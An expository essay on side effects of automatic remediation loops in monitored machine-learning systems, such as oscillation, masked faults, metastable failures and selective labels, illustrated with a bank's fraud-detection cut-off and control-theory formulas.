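# Side effects of automatic correction in monitored machine-learning systems

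## How a monitored model comes to correct itself

A machine-learning model learns a rule from past data and applies it to new cases, for example to decide which card payments to block, which posts to take down or which advertisements to show. Past data go out of date, so an organisation that depends on a model often attaches a monitor, a process that computes a metric on the deployed model and compares it with a limit. A breach of the limit may only alert an engineer, or it may start an automatic repair, in which software trains a new model, restores an old one or changes a setting, and then computes the metric again. This cycle is a remediation loop. It works much like a thermostat, and it can go wrong even when every part works as designed.

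### The parts of the loop

Suppose a bank's model scores every card payment from 0 to 100, with higher scores for payments that look more like past fraud. The bank's software blocks every payment that scores above 90. Customers attempt 100,000 payments a day, and the software blocks about 1,000 of them, or 1%. The bank wants to keep that share between 0.5% and 1.5%, because a higher share probably means many annoyed customers and a lower one probably means missed fraud.

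The metric is the share of payments blocked, which the monitor calculates every hour over the previous 24 hours. The alarm thresholds are the edges of the band. One evening the share reaches 1.6% and crosses the upper threshold, which triggers the software to immediately raise the score needed for a block from 90 to 92, so that it blocks fewer payments. At first, most payments in the 24-hour window were processed under the old setting, so the metric takes a full day to reflect the new setting alone. If the new measurement is back inside the band, the system does nothing more, and if it is still outside, the system changes the score again.

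Engineers often use "threshold" for both the score of 90 and the limit of 1.5%, which causes confusion. The score of 90 is the decision cut-off applied to each payment, while the limit of 1.5% is an alarm threshold that determines when the system changes itself. If the bank raised the cut-off to 92, the software would immediately let through some payments it would otherwise have stopped. Customers wouldn't notice a widening of the band to 2% until the share next climbed.

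### Errors, late labels and drift

Suppose that 150 of the 1,000 payments the software blocks on an ordinary day are fraudulent. The other 850 are honest, so they are false positives. Another 50 fraudulent payments score below 90 and go through, and these are false negatives. Precision is the fraction of blocked payments that are fraudulent, here 150 out of 1,000, or 15%. Raising the cut-off to 92 might cut the blocks to 700, of which 130 are fraudulent. Precision would then rise to about 19%, and missed frauds would rise from 50 to 70.

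The bank uses the share of payments blocked because it can compute that number immediately. Precision looks like a better metric, but the bank can't calculate it without true outcomes, and these arrive some time after the model's decision, a gap called label delay. A cardholder has to notice a strange charge and dispute it, which can take weeks, and the bank may never learn whether a payment it blocked was fraudulent (the problem of selective labels). Monitoring without true outcomes is common. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 136 studies, nearly half of which describe it.

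The monitor is mainly meant to detect drift, a change over time in the data the model receives or in how inputs relate to outcomes. The first kind is usually called data drift. For example, payments from abroad might rise from 5% to 15% of the total in August because customers are on holiday. The second kind is called concept drift. For example, one in 5,000 small payments at petrol stations might be fraudulent until a gang starts testing stolen cards there and the rate rises to one in 50.

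A single number is not enough to distinguish these. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies, describes a website where recorded visits from younger users suddenly drop. The cause might be a marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers, which is harmless. It might also be a rival's sale that has changed behaviour, which calls for retraining, or a broken data pipeline, which calls for a repair. The bank's 1.6% is ambiguous in the same way. It could come from holiday spending, in which case raising the cut-off is reasonable. It could also come from a wave of real fraud, in which case raising the cut-off lets thieves through, or from a fault that records yen as dollars. The bank's rule raises the cut-off to 92 in all three cases.

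### What the system can do

Moving a cut-off is the easiest action, since it needs no labels and takes effect with the next payment. In recalibration, a similar action, software adjusts the model's scores to match observed frequencies without changing the ranking of cases.

Retraining fits a new model to recent data, and it is easy to underestimate how long this takes. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei et al., 2026) describes a controller that retrains only when it has detected drift, has enough labels and has measured a real loss of accuracy. The new model then handles a fifth of the traffic on trial, then all of it, before permanently replacing the old one. With a label delay of 800 cases, the stage before the trials takes 2,690 cases (800 waiting for labels and 1,890 collecting training data), the partial trial takes 2,300 and the full trial takes 1,400. One correction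 therefore takes 6,390 cases from the onset of drift, provided that detecting the drift takes no longer than getting the labels. All three stages include the wait for labels, so at a bank whose labels arrive a month late, the same design would need at least three months for each correction.

Sadeghian and colleagues' controller rolls back to an earlier version of the model when the new one does worse than the old one by a set margin, when it does no better than always guessing the most common answer, or when the incoming data look corrupt. After a rollback for corrupt data, the controller also pauses retraining until 200 cases in a row are clean or a time limit runs out. Other systems switch to a fallback model. An engineer interviewed for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) described a simpler arrangement of this kind, in which a second model takes over if the main model's performance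 drops and the second is still within its range. The second model then serves until somebody fixes the first.

### The case for automation

The simplest argument for automatic correction is speed. Eight of the engineers in *Operationalizing Machine Learning* said that reacting to a fault in a live model often took a long time, and that they had looked for ways to restore performance sooner. One retrained the model every day so that no decline could last longer than a day. Another started a new training run whenever the previous one finished, which was every three to four hours.

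A delayed response does more harm in a large system. At a bank with ten million payments a day, a rise in the share of blocked payments from 1% to 1.6% means 2,500 extra blocks an hour, or 20,000 over an eight-hour night in which nobody reads the alert. *MLOps Monitoring at Scale for Digital Platforms* (2025) starts from the premise that engineers who run such models are scarce and expensive. SE-ML's *Automate Feedback Loops Between Production Monitoring and Training Pipelines*, an entry in a catalogue of engineering practices, argues that without an automated loop, drift goes unaddressed until someone steps in, often too late. It also calls for full re-validation before any new model goes live, and for automatic rollback if the model performs badly.

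A drifting model can make far fewer correct predictions if it is left alone than if it is retrained. Sadeghian and colleagues tested several policies on 13 data streams. On one of them, 452,044 readings from an insect sensor with recurring drift, an untouched model made about 78,500 correct predictions. The same model retrained on a schedule made about 245,500, even after one point was deducted for each retraining. A policy that only raised alerts did no better than leaving the model untouched, because nobody in the simulation answered the alerts. In practice someone eventually would, so the gap measures the effect of waiting and is little evidence of how well people repair models.

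*Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues, 2022) describes Amazon's commercial monitoring service, launched in 2019, and includes a small simulation of when to retrain. The simulated model is a straight line with one input, y = ax + b. After every 100 examples, the true values of a and b shift by a random amount, on average by 1. Retraining makes the model match the true line exactly. One group of systems retrained at fixed intervals, and the other retrained whenever the error over the last 100 observations passed a threshold. Over many runs with random settings, the systems that reacted to error had clearly lower error for the same number of retrainings.

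Later work suggests that result is a special case. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) ran 3,933 simulations with a cap on the number of retrainings and a lag before each new model took effect. When models stayed fixed between retrainings and drift was abrupt or gradual, scheduled retraining beat retraining triggered by errors or drift by roughly 9 to 16 percentage points of accuracy on synthetic data. Triggered retraining did better only when the data switched back and forth between two states. When the model also learned a little from every new case, the choice of policy hardly mattered.

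I think the difference comes down largely to noise.

In the simulation by Nigenda and colleagues, the labels follow the line exactly, so error drops to zero after each retraining and any error is a sign of drift. The model in Dasari's synthetic tests was wrong about 24% of the time before anything had changed, and retraining was triggered at 27%, so ordinary fluctuation set it off and used up much of the retraining budget before the drift began. False alarms are a bigger problem with fraud data. On a public set of 590,000 transactions, 3.5% of them fraudulent, the statistical drift detector used up its whole retraining budget on false alarms in 51 of 54 trial configurations.

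Other evidence still favours triggers. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, replayed nine years of lending from a set of 1.35 million loans. They assigned a cost of five units to each retraining and one to each recalibration. Retraining every year cost 45 units. A policy that acted only when drift and error measures crossed thresholds cost 12, and its scores ranked good and bad loans only slightly worse (0.641 against 0.661, where 0.5 is chance). However, they chose the thresholds by comparing 23 distinct policies on the same nine years, so a lender choosing in advance might do worse. In the tests by Sadeghian and colleagues, when the cost of retraining was low, the schedule came first on seven streams and the drift trigger on five, and they tied on one.

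There is a strong case for correcting a model automatically where drift is real and people are slow to respond. The case for using a monitored metric to decide when to correct it is weaker, and depends on how noisy the metric is and how long a correction takes.

### How often software acts alone

There seem to be no good counts of self-correcting systems, and the nearest figures are old. Zimelewicz, Kalinowski and colleagues (2024), in *ML-Enabled Systems Model Deployment and Monitoring*, surveyed 188 practitioners in early 2022. Asked whether their organisations followed MLOps practices, such as an automated pipeline for retraining and deployment, about 71% of those who answered said no. A third said that fewer than a fifth of deployed projects had any monitoring of their models. It was a convenience sample with many respondents in Brazil, and practice has surely changed since. Even the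 29% who said yes may not have had a remediation loop, since an automated pipeline may still need a person to start it.

In the research literature, too, monitoring tends to alert a person rather than correct the model. Naveed and colleagues define fully automated monitoring as detecting issues and raising alerts without human intervention, so even their most automated category ends with an alert. Their table of tools has columns for alerting, visualisation and log processing, but none for corrective action. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they excluded studies of systems that adapt themselves to runtime problems. In Leest and colleagues' website example, an on-call engineer decides whether to retrain, roll back or wait. Sadeghian and colleagues, citing interview research, treat escalation to a person as routine practice. *MLOps Monitoring at Scale for Digital Platforms* proposes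 statistical alerts that deliberately keep the engineer involved in the retraining decision, because only people have some of the relevant information.

Commercial products can alert a person or start retraining automatically. Nigenda and colleagues mostly describe alarms that go to operators, who then choose a remedy, but they add that the same notifications can start retraining. AWS's current guidance, *MLPERF06-BP04 Monitor, detect, and handle model performance degradation*, recommends both alerting staff and having a pipeline that can retrain the model when performance falls. Whether a person reviews an alarm before the system acts on it therefore often depends on how the system is configured, which outsiders rarely get to see.

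### Four side effects

Four things can go wrong in such a loop even when the monitor computes its metric correctly.

- **Oscillation:** the system corrects too much or too late, and the bank's cut-off goes up one day and down the next.
- **Metric gaming:** the measured number improves while the thing it was meant to measure does not, as when the blocked share returns to its band because more fraud is getting through.
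- **Masking:** the correction restores the metric and leaves the fault in place, so that nobody goes looking for the yen recorded as dollars.
- **Conflict among thresholds:** two monitors pull one setting in opposite directions, for instance when an alarm on fraud losses lowers the cut-off that the alarm on blocked payments has just raised.

Public cases of these side effects differ in how much of the correction was automatic. In some, software measured, decided and acted within minutes. In others, software issued an alert and a person changed the setting, or staff applied a numerical rule by hand.

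## Why correction can cause oscillation

The simplest way for a remediation loop to do harm is to correct a deviation that would have gone away by itself. Every metric fluctuates slightly when nothing is wrong, and correcting these fluctuations adds new error to the next measurement. Late measurements make the problem worse because the loop keeps correcting after the error has gone. Factory engineers faced both problems long before anyone monitored a machine-learning model, and they worked out how strong a correction can safely be.

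### Correcting noise

W. Edwards Deming, a statistician known for his work on quality control, explained the problem with a funnel. Someone holds the funnel over a target and drops marbles through it one at a time. Each marble lands slightly off the target in a random direction. The person can leave the funnel where it is or move it after every drop to cancel the last miss. Under the second rule, if a marble lands two centimetres to the right of the target, the person moves the funnel two centimetres to the left. Singer and Ben-Gal (2007), citing earlier work by Boardman and Boardman, report in *The Funnel Experiment* that this rule doubles the variance of the landing points.

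The result takes only a few lines to derive. Consider left and right only. Let u be the funnel's distance from the target, and let e be the marble's random miss relative to the funnel, with an average of zero and a variance of σ². The misses are independent of one another. The marble lands at y = u + e, and the person then moves the funnel by −k·y, where k is the gain, the share of the measured error that the loop corrects in one step. The new position is

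u(new) = u − k(u + e) = (1 − k)u − k·e

After many drops, the variance of the funnel's position settles at a value V that one more correction leaves unchanged. So V = (1 − k)²V + k²σ², which gives V = kσ²/(2 − k). The marble's own scatter adds another σ², and the variance of the landing point comes to

2σ²/(2 − k)

Full correction (k = 1) gives a variance of 2σ², twice that of an uncorrected funnel. A gain of 0.2 adds only 11%. A gain of 1.8 multiplies the variance by ten, and the variance grows without limit as k approaches 2. In *Cycle to Cycle Manufacturing Process Control*, Hardt and Siu checked the formula on a small metal-bending rig, measuring the angle of each part and using the error to set the punch depth for the next. At a gain of 1.8, the variance rose by a factor of 10.2, against a predicted 10.0. At 0.2, it rose by about 2%, against a predicted 11%.

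The same thing would happen at the bank. Suppose the share of payments it blocks each day follows a bell curve around 1%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, and the causes of the variation differ from day to day. If the bank leaves the decision cut-off alone, the share falls outside the band of 0.5% to 1.5% about one day in 80. If software moves the cut-off every night to cancel that day's deviation in full, the standard deviation rises to 0.28 points, and the share leaves the band about one day in 13. The Deming Institute calls such changes "tampering", Deming's word. One of its examples is adjusting a process when a result falls outside the required range, which is what a system with an alarm threshold does.

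The rule that correction increases variation is too broad. In *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, MacGregor (1990) objected that the experiment's conditions seldom occur in continuous process industries, where active control had given excellent results for decades. In the funnel experiment, each miss is independent of the one before, so the last miss can't help predict the next. Many real deviations persist. When Hardt and Siu repeated their test on an injection-moulding machine, where heat carries over from one part to the next, a gain of 0.2 cut the variance to about 40% of its uncorrected level.

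Whether a loop helps therefore depends on how much of the deviation remains when the correction takes effect. A correction can catch up with a holiday season, which lasts for weeks, but a single unusual day is over before the software acts. In Dasari's simulations, such brief deviations caused the false alarms.

Correction also makes it harder to tell noise from a real change. Singer and Ben-Gal simulated a funnel that moved to cancel the average of the last two misses, and applied standard control charts, which assume independent measurements. One chart flagged more than 40% of the samples from an unchanged process, while two others flagged nothing, even after the researchers changed the process. A team that sets its alarm thresholds before switching on automatic correction may have to set them again afterwards.

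### Correcting late

In the funnel experiment, each correction uses the marble that has just landed. A monitor often measures something older. Leave the noise out, let x(t) be the error at step t, and suppose that the loop corrects a share k of the error from d steps earlier:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−d)

The error dies away only if k is positive and below 2·sin(π/(2(2d+1))). Matsunaga (1999), in *The asymptotic stability of x_{n+1}-x_{n}+Ax_{n-k}=0*, proves a more general version and credits this condition to Levin and May (1976) and Kuruklis (1994). When k equals the upper limit, the error neither grows nor dies away, and it can repeat forever in a cycle of 4d + 2 steps.

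| Delay d (steps) | Gain must stay below | Cycle at the limit (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 10 |
| 30 | 0.05 | 122 |

Suppose there is a delay of one step and a lasting change at step 0 adds an error of 10.

| Step | k = 0.2 | k = 1 | k = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | 6 | −10 | −14 |
| 4 | 4.4 | −10 | −11.6 |
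| 5 | 3.2 | 0 | 5.2 |
| 6 | 2.3 | 10 | 19.1 |
| 7 | 1.7 | 10 | 12.9 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 0 | −10.1 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −10 | −25.5 |

With k = 1.2, the loop subtracts 12 at step 2, which leaves an error of −2. The next correction still uses the error from step 1, which was 10, so the loop subtracts another 12. The error is now −14, larger than the original and in the opposite direction, and each later swing is larger than the one before. With k = 0.2, the loop also corrects for the same error twice, but each correction is small enough that the reduced error appears in the measurements before the error changes sign.

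Suppose the bank wants to hold missed fraud at 50 payments a day, and true labels arrive thirty days after each payment. Every night, software moves the cut-off far enough to remove a share k of the excess measured on payments from thirty days before. The system is stable only if k is below about 0.05, so even a nightly correction of 10% is unstable.

If missed fraud jumps to 60 a day, the loop does not respond for the first thirty days. It then lowers the cut-off every night, each time reducing missed fraud by one a day, and the excess is gone by day 40. But the labels still describe payments from before the first correction, so the loop keeps lowering the cut-off at the same rate for another three weeks. By day 70, missed fraud is about 25 a day below target, and the bank is blocking many honest customers as a result. The loop then overcorrects in the other direction, by more than before.

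### Switching at a threshold

Many loops make one fixed change when the metric crosses an alarm threshold, whatever the size of the error, and undo it when the metric crosses back. Suppose that holiday shopping raises the bank's blocked share to 1.6% at a cut-off of 90, and that a cut-off of 92 would bring it down to 1.12%. Each morning the software sets the cut-off to 92 if the previous day's share was above 1.5% and to 90 otherwise.

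On Monday the cut-off is 90 and the share is 1.6%, so on Tuesday the cut-off rises to 92 and the share falls to 1.12%. That is below the threshold, so on Wednesday the cut-off returns to 90 and the share to 1.6%. The cut-off alternates every day until the holidays end, although customers' spending hasn't changed. A payment that scores 91 goes through on Tuesday and fails on Wednesday.

Because each change has a fixed size, these swings neither grow, as they did with a gain of 1.2, nor die away. A delay makes each swing last longer. If the monitored metric arrives thirty days late, the same rule holds the cut-off at one setting for 31 days and at the other for the next 31, so an analyst looking at a single week might see nothing unusual. Health checks at Amazon Web Services switched much faster in October 2025, when they repeatedly removed working load-balancer capacity and put it back.

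### Failures that outlive their trigger

In the cases so far, the loop over-corrects a disturbance. A loop can also keep a disturbance going after its trigger, such as a surge of traffic, has gone, because the response to the fault produces more of it. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) introduced a common framework for these events, which are called metastable failures.

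The standard example is a retry storm, in which programs resend requests that a server hasn't answered within a few seconds. Resending is sensible when a message has been lost, but if the server is slow because it has too much work, the repeats add to that work. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of a server that could handle ten requests a second and normally received five. Programs waited five seconds for an answer and retried up to five times. The researchers raised the traffic to 15 requests a second for ten minutes, then returned it to five. The server recovered when its queue could hold only 35 requests, but when the queue could hold 150, it had still not recovered half an hour after traffic returned to normal.

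The likely reason is that a full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds to clear at ten requests a second, so each program has timed out and sent a repeat long before the server reaches its request. A full queue of 35 clears in 3.5 seconds, within the five-second wait. The shorter queue turns away more requests during the surge, but the server spends its time on requests that programs are still waiting for.

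*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes 22 failures at 11 organisations, 21 from public incident reports and one from inside Twitter. The search covered more than 600 reports (Huang, 2022). At least four of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services in the previous decade were metastable. The public cases lasted from about ten minutes to more than three days, most commonly four to ten hours. Software kept the failures going, with retries sustaining more than half of them. Engineers had to end most of them, and in over 55% of cases they did so by directly cutting the load on the system.

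These failures are good evidence that the mechanism is real and expensive, but the numbers aren't a failure rate and can't show how often it affects self-correcting models. Organisations tend to publish reports on severe outages, and Huang and colleagues marked several cases as only plausible because the reports lacked detail. The failures also affected databases, networks and other cloud services. At the bank, the mechanism might start when customers retry blocked payments several times. Repeated attempts look like a thief testing a stolen card, so the model would give the next attempt a higher score.

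A more recent case is closer to a remediation loop because the failure was an oscillation. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at an unnamed gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users, based on the company's internal post-mortem. Software called a cluster manager kept a minimum number of servers active. Each active server sent the manager a regular signal, or heartbeat, and the manager treated a missing heartbeat as a crash. It then put the silent server to sleep and woke an idle one.

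When some servers crashed, the others had to take over their work and became too busy to send heartbeats on time. The management software responded by putting these working servers to sleep. Servers went to sleep at once but took longer to wake, so for a while even fewer of them carried the load, and more heartbeats went missing. By the time the replacements were awake, the old servers were asleep and the new ones were overloaded in turn. The number of active servers kept rising and falling even after the crashed machines had recovered. The cycle was entirely automatic, and each component worked as designed.

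In a blog post, Brooker (2021) praised the paper by Bronson and colleagues but said it overstated its novelty, since control engineers and people in health care and operations research already knew such problems well. The stability limit for delayed correction goes back to at least 1976, which supports that view. But knowing the general problem hasn't made particular cases easy to find. At the gaming platform, the cause was not apparent in the code of the manager or the servers.

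### Remedies and their price

The usual way to prevent daily switching is hysteresis, using one threshold to start an action and a different one to end it. The bank could raise the cut-off to 92 when the blocked share passes 1.5% and return to 90 only when the share drops below 1%. The holiday share at a cut-off of 92 is 1.12%, so the cut-off would stay at 92. The gap between the thresholds has to be larger than the effect of the action. If the lower threshold were 1.3%, the cut-off would still alternate every day, because 1.12% is below 1.3%.

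A gap that is too wide can leave a correction in place after it is no longer needed, as happens with the bank's original band of 0.5% to 1.5%. After the holidays, a cut-off of 92 blocks about 0.7% of payments, which is inside the band, so the software never goes back to 90. No alarm sounds, and the bank goes on missing 70 frauds a day instead of the 50 it missed before.

A waiting period deals with delay more directly. If fraud labels take thirty days, the bank can make one correction and then wait for labels on payments processed under the new setting before making another. Each step then lasts 31 days, with no further delay, so the gain can safely be as high as 1. At that gain, the first correction removes a lasting error. The drawback is that the loop can't respond to anything new for a month, so if a gang starts work on the second day, the bank won't correct for it until the month ends.

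Farahbakhsh and colleagues redesigned the cluster manager to order a replacement at once but wait before putting the silent server to sleep. The delay has to be longer than the time a server needs to wake plus the time the manager allows for a heartbeat, so that the replacement is always active before the silent server is put to sleep. They proved that this version stabilizes after any temporary wave of crashes, assuming that overload ends as soon as enough servers are active. Someone still has to measure how long waking takes, and an estimate that is too short could bring the oscillation back.

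Increasing the delay between successive retries also ends a retry storm, but it makes users wait longer for their answers. Farahbakhsh and colleagues prefer to have the server handle original requests before retries, which avoids the extra wait.

Some designs wait for several readings before they act. Lexmond (2023), in a talk to reliability engineers, recommended judging a server's health by its short-term history as well as the latest check. This filters out noise but adds some delay. If a system averages the last seven daily readings, for instance, those readings are on average three days older than the latest one.

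A smaller gain reduces both noise and overshoot, but it leaves the system further behind when conditions really are changing. Hardt and Siu reproduce a formula for this from earlier work on silicon manufacturing. If the process drifts by κ standard deviations of noise at every step and there is no extra delay, the average squared error, in units of σ², is

2/(2 − k) + (κ/k)²

The first term is the funnel result, and the second is the error added by lagging behind the drift. With a drift of 0.1 standard deviations per step, a gain of 1 gives an error of 2.01, and a gain of 0.3 gives 1.29, close to the best possible. A gain of 0.05 gives 5.03, so correcting very little is much worse here than correcting everything. In the bending experiment, a drift of 1.51 degrees per part with a gain of 0.5 left a constant error of 3 degrees, which matches the formula.

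Long delays make this trade-off severe. When labels arrive thirty days late, the bank has to keep its nightly gain below about 0.012 to avoid any overshoot. At a gain of 0.01, an error takes 83 days to fall by half.

Rate limits cap how far or how often a setting can move, whatever the size of the error. They are easy to explain to staff and protect against a single absurd measurement, but small steps add up. If the bank allows half a point a night and labels arrive thirty days late, the cut-off can move about 15 points before anyone has evidence about the first move. A limit tight enough to prevent this would also slow the bank's response in a real emergency. A cap on retries similarly protects the server but leaves some users without an answer that one more attempt would have produced. *Analysis for Better Resilience* (Isaacs, 2026) described work at Amazon Web Services on this trade-off.

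The most ambitious remedy is to model the delay. The software records corrections whose results haven't arrived yet and subtracts their expected effect from the measured error. In the fraud example, it would remove the whole excess of 10 on the first night it had evidence. The labels would still show an excess of 10 for the next month, but the software would subtract the 10 it had already corrected and make no further correction.

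This allows a fast response without overshoot if the estimate of each correction's effect is accurate. If the change in the cut-off removes only seven of the ten, the other three go unnoticed for a month. Hardt and Siu summarise a guideline by Vander Wiel and Tucker that starts with such a model, including measurement delays. The guideline then adds a control chart to the corrected process, and when the chart signals an alarm, people look for the cause and remove it if they can. That last step takes staff time that automation was meant to save.

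### Where the linear theory stops

All these formulas assume that the error changes in a known, fixed proportion to the correction. Small changes to a cut-off roughly meet this assumption, but their effect still depends on how many payments score near the cut-off that week. If the bank's software uses a figure of 15% for the blocks removed by a one-point change, and the true figure is 30%, a loop with a nominal gain of 0.6 has an actual gain of 1.2, which is unstable with a delay of one step. Hardt and Siu list as a limitation that their method requires knowing the ratio of effect to correction, which often varies a great deal. Their moulding machine also ran out of range, because the setting they adjusted could change a part by no more than 0.004 inches. A cut-off on a scale of 0 to 100 also has a limited range.

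Retraining fits the theory much less well, since it has no setting for the gain. If a model trains on the last 90 days of data and fraud changed nine days ago, about a tenth of its examples come from the new conditions. The model might learn the new pattern completely from those examples or miss it altogether, so its gain isn't necessarily 0.1. The retrained model might also make mistakes on payments that the old one handled well, so a single error x no longer describes its condition. The delay varies from payment to payment, and because of selective labels, each model also affects which outcomes the bank can use to train the next one.

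So the limit of 0.05 for labels thirty days late is a reasonable guide for changing the cut-off nightly, but not a safety limit for nightly retraining. Late labels and noisy metrics are still reasons to retrain less aggressively, but engineers have to simulate or test their particular pipeline to find out how much less.

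## How correction distorts the metric and hides the fault

If a correction loop has a safe gain, the metric returns to its target. The correction can then mask the fault, because a flat line on the chart shows only that the correction is working.

### Where the disturbance goes

Let y be the metric's distance from its target. Let d be the distance that a disturbance would cause if nothing corrected it, and let u be the effect of the correction. Then

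y = d + u

After each measurement, the loop changes the correction by a share k of the remaining error:

u(new) = u − k·y

The loop stops changing u only when y is zero, which happens when u = −d. The metric is then on target, and the disturbance shows up only in the correction. With a gain of 0.5 and a sudden disturbance of 10, successive values of y are 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 and 0.6, while u goes from 0 to −9.4. An engineer who later looks only at y can't tell whether d is 10 or zero.

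A slow fault may never show up in the metric. If d grows by c at every step, y settles at c/k, the constant lag that Hardt and Siu measured on their bending rig, while u keeps moving by c per step. At the bank, a decaying input might push the blocked share down by 0.01 percentage points each day. With a gain of 0.5, the share would sit 0.02 points below its target, a tenth of the ordinary daily variation. After 50 days the correction would be adding half a percentage point, which is half of everything the bank blocks.

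A sudden fault does its damage faster. Suppose that the bank's software moves the decision cut-off to hold the blocked share at exactly 1%. One of the model's inputs records whether the customer has used the same phone or computer before. A software update breaks this input so that every device looks familiar, and scores fall, most of all for thieves who use stolen cards on new devices. The numbers might look like this:

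| Per day | Before the fault | Fault, no correction | Fault, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | 90 | 90 | 84 |
| Payments blocked | 1,000 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Frauds among them | 150 | 50 | 80 |
| Precision | 15% | 12.5% | 8% |
| Frauds missed | 50 | 150 | 120 |

The loop keeps the blocked share at 1%. Without it, the share would fall to 0.4%, below the old alarm threshold of 0.5%, and an engineer would get an alert. The correction catches 30 more frauds a day, but it also blocks 570 more honest payments. The bank can't see precision fall from 15% to 8%, because it seldom learns whether a blocked payment was fraudulent. It learns about missed frauds only weeks later, when their rise from 50 to 120 a day looks like an increase in fraud.

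In real data, the fraud rate can fall at least as steeply with the score as it does in these invented scores. Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018), in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, scored 2.4 million cards with a working detection system. Fraudulent cards made up 62% of those that scored above 0.99 out of 1, 23% of those above 0.95, and 0.35% of those between 0.49 and 0.51. A loop that lowers a cut-off to fill a quota soon reaches cases where fraud is rare.

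Since u ends up equal to −d, the size of the correction is the best running estimate of the disturbance and needs its own monitor. The bank could set an alarm for when the cut-off is more than three points from its value at the last human review. In the example, that alarm would sound as the cut-off moved from 90 to 84. It wouldn't identify the cause, because a holiday season also moves the cut-off, but it would prompt someone to investigate. Retraining and rollback have no single u, so the nearest equivalents are the number of retrainings this month and the number of hours a fallback model has been serving in place of the main one.

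### Repair without diagnosis

The bank's loop lowers the cut-off for any fall in the blocked share, whatever caused it. Rauba, Kacprzyk and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Healing Machine Learning*, call such methods reason-agnostic, and argue that each of them depends on an assumption that nobody has checked. Automatic retraining assumes that, on the data now arriving,

expected loss of the retrained model < expected loss of the current model

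where loss is a measure of prediction error. Going back to an old model assumes the same inequality with the old model on the left, which holds only if the conditions it learned from are still relevant.

In one example, a sensor malfunction corrupts a single batch of data, leaving 80% of its labels unrelated to the inputs. Accuracy on the batch collapses, the monitor detects the drop, and the system retrains on the corrupted batch. The new model is worse than the old one. Doing nothing would have been better, since the next batch is clean.

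Even successful retraining can hide a fault. If the bank retrains after its device input breaks, the new model relies on the other inputs because the broken one no longer carries information. Some of the lost accuracy comes back, which removes the urgency of repairing the input. When somebody eventually repairs it, the model in service does not use it.

Rauba and colleagues propose a system with four stages. *Monitoring* scores how likely it is, from 0 to 1, that the model has degraded. *Diagnosis* assigns a probability to each possible reason. *Adaptation* chooses candidate repairs according to those probabilities, and *testing* tries them on relevant data and keeps the one with the lowest loss. In their illustration, a model that predicts diabetes gets a monitoring score of 0.95. The diagnosis gives 95% to faulty data, 3% to concept drift and 2% to overfitting. One candidate repair deletes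 impossible values, such as ages above 200, and retrains the model. Another adds combinations of inputs to the model. The first does better on new data, so the system adopts it. The researchers also built and tested a version in which a language model makes the diagnosis.

The argument against blind repair is sound, though "reason-agnostic" is a matter of degree. Even when Sadeghian and colleagues' controller pauses for corrupt data, it is making a small diagnosis. It is harder to know whether a diagnosis is right. Rauba and colleagues measure a diagnosis's quality by entropy, which is lowest when all the probability falls on one reason, so a wrong diagnosis can score as well as a correct one if it is equally confident. The testing stage has to catch such mistakes, but can do so only if the outcomes it uses are sound and represent all the cases the model handles.

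### Outcomes that never arrive

When a model acts on its own predictions, the outcomes needed to check them are often missing. The bank's missing outcomes for blocked payments are an example of this selective-labels problem, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising for machine learning in 2017. Medicine has a much older version called verification bias. Doctors order a definitive test mainly for patients who already seem ill, so a study of tested patients misrepresents how well a diagnostic method works on everyone. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives another example from bail decisions, where detention before trial removes the outcome that a risk score is supposed to predict. It also cites research in which tests on approved loan applicants misrepresented both the accuracy and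 the fairness of a model for all applicants.

Transactions with missing outcomes can outnumber those with known ones. *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fraud model trained at eBay on about 2.06 million approved transactions with known outcomes and 3.91 million blocked ones without, though the ratio in eBay's overall traffic may differ. In place of each missing outcome, the method uses a reward that depends mainly on the newest risk model's score for the transaction. At a setting that caught 80% of fraud by value, 55% of the value the new system blocked was fraudulent, compared with 50% for a system that learned from approved transactions alone. But the score is still a prediction, and if the newest model is wrong about a type of payment that the old system always blocked, there are no outcomes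 to correct it.

Retraining on the visible cases can make matters worse without limit. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove this in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* with a deliberately extreme example, which can be pictured as a lender whose applicants would all repay. Nine applicants in ten are type A and one in ten is type B. The model has one setting, a number from zero to some maximum, that controls how strongly it favours B over A. At zero, the best setting, the lender accepts everyone. At any higher setting it accepts only type B. It then sees only type B applicants, all of whom repay, and retraining on that evidence moves the setting to the maximum. The lender turns away 90% of its applicants, all of whom would have repaid, while recording a repayment rate of 100%.

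### Outcomes the model changes

In the lender's case nobody's behaviour changes, but people often act on a prediction and so change the outcome it is later judged by. This effect is called performativity. For example, a doctor who sees a high predicted risk of heart disease prescribes a drug, the drug works, and the patient stays well. If software then retrains the model on those records, patients of this kind appear to be at low risk, so the new model gives them low scores and fewer of them get the drug (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022, *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*).

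A model that is retrained repeatedly may settle down. Valdrighi and colleagues restate a 2020 theorem by Perdomo and colleagues about the product of two sensitivities: how much the population changes when the model changes, and how much the best-fitting model changes when the population does. If this product, which works like the gain of a feedback loop, is below 1, each retraining changes the model less than the one before, and the model converges. But the proof requires outcomes for everybody, so the guarantee fails with selective labels, where outcomes are known for only some people.

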